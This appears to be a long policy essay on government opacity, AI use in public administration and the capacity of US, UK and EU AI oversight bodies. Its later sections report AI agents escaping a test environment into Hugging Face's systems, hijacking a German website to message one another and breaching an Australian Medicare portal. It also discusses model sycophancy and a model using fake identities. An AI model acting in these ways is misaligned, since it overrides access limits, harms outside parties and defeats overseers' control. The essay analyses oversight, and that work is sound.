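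The weak point in Alston and Carugati's argument is the claim that accelerating technology must eventually outrun any correction, which assumes that corrections cannot also speed up. Some of their own examples suggest otherwise. Police requests to Google for lists of phones near a crime scene rose from a handful in 2016 to more than 11,000 in 2020. Google then changed how it stored the data, which made such searches largely obsolete before the Supreme Court heard a challenge to them in April 2026. Encrypted messaging spread to most everyday users without any new law. The wartime census provision lapsed on schedule, though too late for the people it had harmed. Alston and Carugati rely on a stylised model and American cases, and do not measure whether opacity has fallen overall.

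### What else opacity hides

Opacity also protects people who cheat, such as households that stay off the tax register. Carugati and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that governments lose $500 billion to $600 billion a year to tax evasion, which has become easier because money moves readily between countries. Ethiopia, which had very low tax revenue, began digitising tax filing in 2010. Income tax revenue then rose by 12 per cent and value-added tax revenue by 48 per cent, though some of the increase might have happened anyway.

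Alston and Carugati accept much of this. They point out that the same person may want the state to leave her messages alone, find an abducted child and tax the income that other people hide. They conclude that no expert can calculate the right amount of opacity, so legislatures should decide it openly instead of letting it change with each purchase by a police department. That seems right, but their single scale for a whole society reveals little about who gets the opacity. A tax evader with a foreign company may have plenty, while a benefit claimant whose income the state checks automatically has almost none. A country could make both of them equally visible without changing its average opacity.

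Better technology can reduce the conflict in some cases. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets someone prove one fact without revealing anything else. A claimant could prove that her income is below the limit for a benefit without disclosing her salary or employer. Alston and Carugati warn that such checks may become so painless that people stop asking whether the government should make them.

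### Measuring an agency and its overseers separately

A new source of information can strengthen an agency while weakening the courts or officials meant to supervise it. US immigration authorities, for example, buy location data on drivers from private companies. This makes them dependent on the companies but also lets them avoid asking a judge for a warrant, so it has features of both the path to an absent state and the path to a despotic one.

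In May 1942 President Roosevelt ordered agencies that wanted statistical information from the Census Bureau to send a copy of each request to an office led by Stuart Rice, who coordinated federal statistics. By August, Rice was complaining to three agencies in writing that they had not done so, and he listed 31 requests made in 96 days. According to Anderson and Seltzer, agencies later often went straight to census officials. Counting the records that agencies obtained would have shown that the government was becoming more capable, but judging whether it was also becoming harder to supervise would have required counting the notices that reached Rice.

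Counting how often an overseer acts is also not enough to judge how well it checks a government. The secret court that supervised the bulk collection of phone records renewed the programme more than thirty times, under fourteen different judges. But the court heard almost entirely from the government, and the public learned of the programme only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it.

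## What changes when AI prepares the information officials act on?

Government officials decide cases from files that others have prepared, as did the judges who kept renewing the phone-records programme, and AI now does part of that preparation. In the latest official count, reported in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, up from 1,757 the year before. Many of these tools summarise text, look for patterns in data or answer questions.

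Agencies classed 445 of these uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must report how they test and monitor such tools and how people can appeal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of this information.

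The total is only a rough guide to how much AI officials use. Brookings counted more uses in 2024, so it puts the growth at 69 per cent, and it thinks some of that comes from clearer reporting rules. Only 1,818 of the uses had reached a pilot or regular operation, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). But the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. The White House budget office also lets agencies list ordinary commercial software as a group unless a use is high-impact, under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). If an official asks the assistant in her word processor to summarise a 90-page file, the inventory may not record it.

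Meanwhile the government was losing staff. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that the civilian workforce of 22 large agencies fell by 11.3 per cent, from 2.27 million in December 2024 to 2.01 million in January 2026. The Treasury lost 26 per cent of its staff, the Environmental Protection Agency 24 per cent and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 15 per cent. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 technology and data workers left between 20 January and the end of 2025, a net loss of 17,228 after hiring.

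Departures have since returned to about their usual rate, but some specialist posts remain unfilled. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) shows that the Department of Veterans Affairs hired six disability claims examiners between January and August 2026. It usually hires about 1,000 in those months, and about 2,600 examiners have left since January 2025.

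The cuts and the spread of AI happened together, and Caputo treats them as parts of the same change, but the figures do not show that AI replaced the people who left. Most resigned or retired after presidential orders to shrink the workforce, and the inventory does not match tools to vacant posts. Veterans Affairs has the most high-impact uses of any agency, at 215, but many of its AI tools are for health care, not disability claims.

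### Twenty-six minutes a day

Between September and December 2024, 20,000 British government employees tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises inside ordinary office software. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. A longer trial at the Department for Work and Pensions, which Markson (2026) describes in *Copilot trial*, found a saving of 19 minutes a day, and 73 per cent of participants said the quality of their work had improved.

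These figures are weak evidence of better government. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* (2026) notes that the pensions department did not hand out licences at random, had no measurements from before the trial and relied on staff's reports about themselves. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial that looked for effects beyond users' own impressions. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot*, the trial found small time savings but no evidence of higher productivity, and colleagues without the tool had not noticed any increase. Some participants also found made-up information in Copilot's output.

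In Australia, quality improved less than speed, and checking and editing the AI's output used up some of the time it saved, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. All these trials ended by March 2025, and AI models have improved greatly since, so the savings may be larger now. But in a survey of the whole British civil service in autumn 2025, only a quarter of respondents said AI was saving them at least an hour a week (Dunton 2026, *People Survey 2025*). Saving 26 minutes a day would amount to more than two hours a week.

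Speeding up individual tasks also doesn't necessarily speed up an agency. *AI in government* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of federal retirement files, which are kept on paper underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. Software that extracts data from a scanned file in seconds would barely shorten the wait, because someone still has to fetch the paper.

Officials can save time because AI drafts faster or because they skip a check, and the trials' averages do not separate the two. This difference strongly affects who is really making the decision.

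### A deer at court

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that a ruler can keep the right to decide while power passes to whoever selects, routes and drafts what reaches him. This is a form of the principal-agent problem in which the agent can gain power without disobeying, as long as checking his work takes the ruler more effort than accepting it. Niu takes three cases from imperial China, each with a different mechanism, and finds a counterpart to each in current AI systems.

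In 207 BC Zhao Gao, chancellor to the Second Emperor of Qin, wanted to seize power and needed to know which officials would resist. He presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some kept silent, some said a horse, and some said a deer. Zhao Gao later brought charges against those who had said deer, and after that the whole court feared him.

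The trick taught officials that telling the truth was dangerous. The emperor could see the animal for himself, but he then had nobody to correct him about things he could not see, such as the rebellions spreading through the provinces.

Niu's modern counterpart is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train the models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate agreeable answers more highly, a model learns to agree, much as the officials learned to say "horse". *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured this in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. A minister who asks for the case for closing a hospital reveals her leaning, which could make a chatbot less likely to raise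 arguments against closure.

But the comparison is imperfect. Zhao Gao punished honesty for his own ends, whereas the pressure on a language model comes from the tastes of the people it serves. The model is more like the courtiers of a vain king, who flatter him without any plot. The problem should also be easier to correct, because if the minister wants to hear the case against closure, she can ask for it a minute later, and nobody risks prosecution for supplying it.

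### The eunuchs' queue

After the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763, the Tang emperors needed to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. These eunuchs, the Commissioners for Privy Affairs, gradually gained the authority to move some reports forward and hold others back. They could therefore influence the emperor's decisions without forging anything. For example, if news of a famine reached him a week after he had approved a campaign, it could not affect that decision.

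AI systems that answer questions from an agency's own documents work through a similar queue. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, has four steps:

1. Software converts every document into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the official's question in the same way.
3. It finds the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and keeps perhaps the top ten.
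4. A language model writes an answer using only those ten.

Suppose an official asks how well a programme has reduced fraud, and the archive holds 5,000 documents. The ten closest to the question are likely to be evaluations and briefings about reducing fraud. Two hundred letters from people the programme wrongly accused may rank lower, because they are mostly about unpaid rent and unanswered phone calls. The official may never learn that the letters exist, even though nobody has censored them. A clerk could also omit the letters, but she might remember them, and the official could ask her what she had left out. Niu proposes that the software keep a list of the documents it found and excluded, with a reason for each.

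Ranking can also determine whose case officials look at first, as with software that triages threats for FBI field offices. In 2024 agencies had to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The 2025 rules narrowed this to AI that forms the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that were flagged in the first inventory but not the second, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of them for triage. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. But AI can seriously influence decisions that officials make themselves, as the Tang eunuchs did even though the emperor made every decision.

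### The slip of paper

The Hongwu emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty, abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to rule directly. But one man could not read all the reports arriving from the provinces, so a group of secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve a reply, which he did in red ink. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Someone still had to do the chief minister's work, and the power to shape decisions went to the people who did it.

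Niu compares the slips to drafts written by AI. Approving a draft takes seconds, but rejecting it means going back to the file and starting again. An official who has to send 40 benefit letters in an eight-hour day, for example, has 12 minutes for each. If AI drafts them all, she might read them in 80 minutes, at two minutes each. But checking a draft properly against the claimant's file might take 20 minutes, and checking all 40 would take more than 13 hours, so she will check a few and sign the rest.

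Language models make this harder than older software did, because their mistakes read like correct answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the fluent explanations accompanying their advice make it more believable. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined him. Niu rightly treats the episode as the same kind of failure as the Ming slips, but the error came out because the opposing lawyers had every reason to check the brief, and a person who receives a wrong benefit letter rarely has anyone with that much reason to check it.

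Niu is less convincing about who takes the blame. The argument relies on Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a machine she barely controls. But Niu also argues that an official who follows the AI into an error can blame the system, whereas one who wrongly overrules it takes the blame alone. Both happen, but they give officials opposite incentives. An official who can blame the system has a reason to defer to it, while one who expects to be blamed for its mistakes has a good reason to look for them.

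The historical evidence also comes from hostile sources. Sima Qian, who recorded the story of the deer, served the dynasty that replaced the Qin. Scholar-officials, the eunuchs' rivals, compiled the Tang history about 150 years after that dynasty fell. The cases illustrate how an intermediary can gain power, but they are not evidence of how often this happens.

### Ten countries and a quiet record

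Niu also tested the theory on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. The theory predicts that more digitised governments will have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, because digital administrations absorb their failures before outsiders notice. For each country and year, Niu checked whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn largely from news reports, contained at least one incident. Niu measured digitisation using the previous year's score on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates how far people can deal with their government online, from 0 to 1.

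The main model compares each country with itself over time. It treats the chance of a recorded incident as the sum of a fixed level for the country, a steady yearly trend, and a coefficient multiplied by the index. Niu estimated that coefficient at −1.004, so a country whose score rose by 0.1 would be about 10 percentage points less likely to have any recorded incident the following year. A second model, based on odds, gave a coefficient of −6.337, so the same rise would cut the odds by about 47 per cent.

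Digitisation had no clear link with the number of incidents per million people (coefficient −0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu concludes that digitisation affects whether failures become public but has little effect on their scale once they do.

The statistical support is weak. The standard error on the main estimate is 0.498, nearly half the estimate. With only ten countries, the usual 95 per cent range for a 0.1 rise in the index runs from a fall of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 1. The odds model just passes the conventional test of significance, but it uses only six countries because it must drop those that had an incident every year or never had one. Calculations of this kind tend to understate the uncertainty when there are so few countries. Niu calls the test a "plausibility probe" and describes the results as suggestive.

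The data have other problems too. The UN publishes its index only every second year, so about half of the yearly values cannot be new measurements. Public attention to AI jumped after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which a steady trend cannot capture. More seriously, the database includes the failures of private companies, such as self-driving car crashes, and there is no obvious way that better online government services would keep these out of the news.

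Even if the link is real, it could mean that digitised governments simply make fewer mistakes. Imagine two countries where an agency's software makes 50 serious errors in a year and only one appears in the public record. In the first, the agency hides the other 49. In the second, staff find and correct the other 49 before anyone is harmed. Niu accepts that the public record is the same in both cases, and argues that this is itself the problem, because citizens cannot tell an agency that corrects its errors from one that hides them.

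That worry is reasonable, but it does not make hiding any more likely than solving. Niu's evidence for hiding is that both Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal happened in highly digitised countries. Both cases eventually became scandals, so they are not evidence about digital services that have run quietly because they work. Robodebt was not especially quiet either, since critics were attacking it loudly by early 2017. An independent auditor could distinguish between the two explanations by checking a random sample of decisions in each country and counting the errors, including those nobody complained about.

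### Do officials defer to the machine?

The Ming mechanism depends on officials accepting the information they are given, and researchers can test directly whether they do. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice and ignore evidence against it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than a person's.

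Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second, with 904 people, found the same. But participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

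The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again showed no preference for the algorithm. This time the participants did not follow the stereotype either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently broken, had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

These results are reassuring about algorithms in particular, but they do little to weaken Niu's argument. The experiments measured whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser, and the emperors' advisers were all human. An official who defers equally to both can still be led by whichever one prepares her files.

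Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied an American child-protection hotline where software gave call screeners a score for the risk to each child. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The screeners changed their behaviour when the software arrived, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They also had other information about the family, which an official who read an AI summary in place of the file would not have.

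Training or experience may also make people less likely to follow wrong advice from AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets at West Point and members of the public did identification tasks with advice from an AI system. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, the cadets still followed it 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the design of the software and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

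None of these experiments followed officials who work from AI drafts all day, as many may soon do. How much time officials have is likely to matter a great deal, because earlier research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely more on automated advice. If the US Treasury's total workload had stayed the same since December 2024, each remaining employee would have about 35 per cent more work. AI might make up the difference, but only if employees do not spend the time it saves checking its output.

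## How much can today's AI oversight bodies see and do?

To check an AI company's claims about a new model, an official needs access to the model, colleagues who can test it, and some way to make the company act on the results. The main oversight bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union each lack at least one of these. The American centre has expert staff but little money and no legal power. Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger, but it also depends on companies' consent. The EU's AI Office can compel companies to cooperate, but has struggled to hire people who can use that power.

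### An American centre with three names

The Biden administration founded the US centre as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

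CAISI's staff test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to listen to them.

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took details of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety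 agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

The centre also seems to have had little influence when the government did intervene. The Commerce Department used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The centre apparently tested one of them days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, the results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. The centre's experts could not block a release themselves or require anyone to wait for their opinion.

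Some testing has moved to the intelligence agencies. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified programme to measure how useful models are for cyberattacks. Participating developers give the government access to any model that crosses a threshold for up to 30 days before they release it to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the threshold is secret, and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets it and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There is a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer who knew them could train a model to get the score it wanted, but this does not require hiding who checks the examiners. The article proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and do not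 depend on the developers for funding.

In November, two former officials said the administration had also recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money, and a body without powers does need a powerful supporter. The critics' worry is harder to dismiss now that the reports are no longer public, because outsiders would have nothing to compare an altered finding with. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

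The administration's wider policy relies heavily on the companies. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. It has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

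### What Britain gets for its money

ABC News puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million, because it adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

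The British institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It started with £100 million, pays more than the civil service normally does, and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. In mid-2026 it had more than three times as many staff as the American centre, so if it still had around 250, the American centre had fewer than about 83.

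The British institute cannot order a company to do anything, but developers report its work in the documents they publish with their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that the American centre found. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies decide whose discoveries to mention, and the American centre may have reported its own privately to the government. The British institute also has better connections within its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

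The British institute has no legal power to insist on testing a model, so a developer could refuse to let it test the next one. Ministers would then have to decide whether to object.

American legislators have considered closing the gap in resources. In June the House science committee voted unanimously to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient. He proposed raising it to $100 million and lifting a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. Congress must also vote separately to provide any money it authorises.

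### Forty people in Brussels

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, and to access and evaluate the models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Refusing a request for information is itself an offence, wherever the company has its headquarters. For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million, about sixteen times the AI Office's 2025 funding of €46.5 million ($55 million).

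Reports differ on how many people wield these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The 140 covers the whole office, which also has many duties unrelated to frontier models. The 36 and "over 40" probably describe the same unit on different dates, or with and without its support staff. Either way, about 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, do the work that matters most for frontier models.

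Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units need at least 200 people between them. In 2025 the whole office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. Virkkunen's later figure suggests that it fell short of the planned total of 160.

Recruits to the EU's AI Office must be EU citizens, and there is unofficial pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Advertised salaries in 2025 ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax. That is good pay in most of Europe, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. In autumn 2025 the posts of head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser were both vacant. At least two people left that year for the British institute. The American centre pays federal salaries, so it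 faces the same competition from AI companies.

The Commission sent out its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power. By late November it had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic with further questions (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

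A spokesperson described these questions to the press. The Commission also publishes summaries of meetings at which the AI Office reports on its enforcement work, but outsiders can't easily judge how well the companies have answered.

Regulators themselves may also find this hard to judge. Some of the strictest duties under the EU's AI Act depend on what developers report about themselves. For example, the Act presumes that a model needs extra safeguards once its training has used a certain amount of computing, and the developer calculates that amount. In an open letter to EU leaders, several campaign groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. They also want the Commission to go beyond asking questions to running evaluations and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market. One lawyer can write a letter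 demanding documents in an afternoon, but checking a company's test results may take a team of engineers weeks.

### Finding out that something went wrong

Even an overseer with strong powers has to know what to ask about. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the public learned of several incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had got into other people's computer systems.

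In late July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The European Commission could not yet compel anyone to explain, because its new powers took effect about a week later. It sent its first formal requests about a month after they did.

Disclosure took longer in other cases. In May, OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a message board for one another. The public learned of this from Reuters on 4 September. OpenAI officials had known for some weeks by then, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Australia's government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information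 Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The German case involved two delays. The agents acted in May, but the company's officials apparently did not know until the summer, and they then kept it to themselves for weeks. A reporting law can shorten the second delay but not the first. For example, a law might require companies to report within 15 days of discovery. If an agent broke into a website on 10 May and its developer noticed on 10 August, a report on 25 August would meet the deadline but come 107 days after the break-in.

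The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaching it. A company's lawyers might reasonably decide that a hijacked message board is not "serious" because it harms few people. But an agent's escape from its test environment matters mainly because of what a more capable agent might do next time, and a definition based on the damage done would miss that.

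The United States has no federal duty of this kind for frontier developers. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The letter also mentioned several whistleblowers. Employees may be the only people outside management who know about an incident, but speaking up can be risky. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, and one of them said it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

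An overseer can also test models itself. The British institute, for example, published a report on an Anthropic model that had taken on several fake identities. Such testing depends less on the company's candour, but it covers only the models the institute has and the situations its staff think of. Nobody can test in advance for every website an agent might reach. After an intrusion, the evidence is usually in the developer's and the victim's records, and the victim may see only that somebody broke in, not that it was an AI.

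### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have required independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, and its duties grew with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national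 rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, but generally let states regulate how people use AI. Policy Gradients, a think-tank publication, described the bill as unusually promising. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Trahan's revised version, from November, addresses that objection by setting a federal minimum that states can exceed. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

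The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, which ARI and the other groups had asked for in September. Without them, an audit can establish only whether a company did what it promised. Suppose a developer's plan allows it to release any model that completes fewer than half of a set of dangerous tasks. An auditor who finds that a new model completes 40 per cent has to report that the company complied, even if she thinks 10 per cent would be alarming. The case for waiting is that officials may not yet know enough to write good standards, and that bad ones would be hard to remove. In the meantime, the regulator could at least learn from auditors' reports.

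Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a similar proposal from OpenAI because such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that the agency can keep up with releases. The same objection applies to the MONITOR Act.

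By a rough calculation, examining every major new model could take up nearly all of the American centre's technical staff time. If five developers each released four major models a year, and each model took ten people six weeks to examine, the work would occupy about 26 people full time. The centre has about 29 technical staff, if it employs about 80 people and has the same proportion of technical staff as the British institute. An agency that falls behind must either delay releases or approve models it has not properly examined. MONITOR would give the testing to private verification organisations, which would reduce the agency's work, but the government would still need people who can tell a good test from a bad one.

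The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, and the only one with current sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. The government would set safety standards, and its own evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against others, so a company in Hugging Face's position could presumably recover its losses. The centre could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

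The proposed law's biggest flaw, according to Hashim and colleagues, is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If it became law in March 2027, the evaluators would start work around September 2028. Starting sooner would be difficult because the centre has so far failed to find the money to hire and train the people it would need.

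The proposals also share a problem that more money would not solve. A Commerce Secretary who can block a dangerous model can also block one because the administration dislikes its maker, and the White House removed Burns partly because he had worked for a company it disliked. The department's main job is to promote economic growth, which sometimes conflicts with safety, and legislators have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or War departments. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, the president can probably dismiss members of an independent commission at will, so creating one is no longer the obvious solution.

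None of the three bills will pass in its present form before the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it moves very fast. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Trump could still veto anything that Congress passes.

### Evaluators with a desk at the lab

Support for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies extends beyond the SAFE AI Act. In September, Schiff called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California proposed independent monitors in AI labs, along with emergency shutdown powers.

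These plans differ over who employs the evaluators. A developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and a strict auditor may lose the next contract. Government evaluators have no such reason to please the company. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from scratch. The risk is that government evaluators would answer to political superiors instead, as the American centre's staff do.

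Companies can fairly object that every extra person with access to unreleased models is another possible source of leaks, but governments have long vetted inspectors for places with more dangerous secrets. Keeping inspectors may be harder than vetting them. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants have to move to another posting after some years, but an AI evaluator might leave for a job with the developer at many times the salary.

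An evaluator's usefulness also depends on which records she can search. If one had been working at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 with access to its incident reports, she could have learned of the German website as soon as company officials did, weeks before Reuters published the story. To find out in May, she would have needed to search the agents' activity logs herself and recognise what she was looking at, since the company's own staff apparently had not.

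## How is AI unlike the telegraph and the computer?

Unlike a telegraph line, which could not check the messages it carried for signs of fraud, AI can help with its own oversight. An evaluator inside an AI company would probably need AI to search the activity logs, because agents can write far more in a day than she could read. AI also improves faster than railways or computers spread, can act without anyone directing each step, and is made partly by the companies that oversight bodies watch. Any of these differences might make the history of older technologies a poor guide.

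### Reading records as well as producing them

Punched cards and computers let governments produce records faster than anyone outside could read them. Caputo thinks oversight kept falling behind because scarce human experts still had to work through those records. He argues that AI might change this because it can work through complicated records itself, cheaply enough for courts, legislatures and the public to use.

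Suppose an agency proposes a pollution rule that would cost $1 billion now and prevent $2 billion of harm twenty years from now. Economists discount future benefits by a percentage for each year. At 3 per cent, the benefit is worth about $1.1 billion today and the rule looks worthwhile. At 7 per cent, it is worth about $0.5 billion and the rule looks wasteful. The conclusion depends on the percentage, which the agency may have explained in a footnote on page 900. Caputo proposes that congressional staff should be able to ask an AI system, loaded with the whole record, which assumptions the conclusion depends on and how it would change under others. Similarly, someone refused a disability benefit, who now gets a form letter, could learn what evidence her claim lacked.

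He expects AI to help most with mass decisions that apply settled criteria, such as benefit claims. It would help less with technical rules, because it cannot remove the uncertainty in the science. Some decisions require officials to weigh one value against another, such as the safety of a drug against patients' access to it. For these, he would have AI set out the choice and people make it, because a political decision could otherwise be mistaken for a technical one.

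Caputo says his argument depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of what agencies do. If an AI system decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and an audit of it costs $200,000, the audit costs $2 a claim. If the system later decides a million claims a year and the same audit still covers it, the cost falls to 20 cents a claim. But if the extra claims are of nine new kinds, and each kind needs its own $200,000 audit, the cost is $2 a claim again. Caputo accepts that in that case his proposals would only add another layer of paperwork.

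### Dossiers, updates and audits

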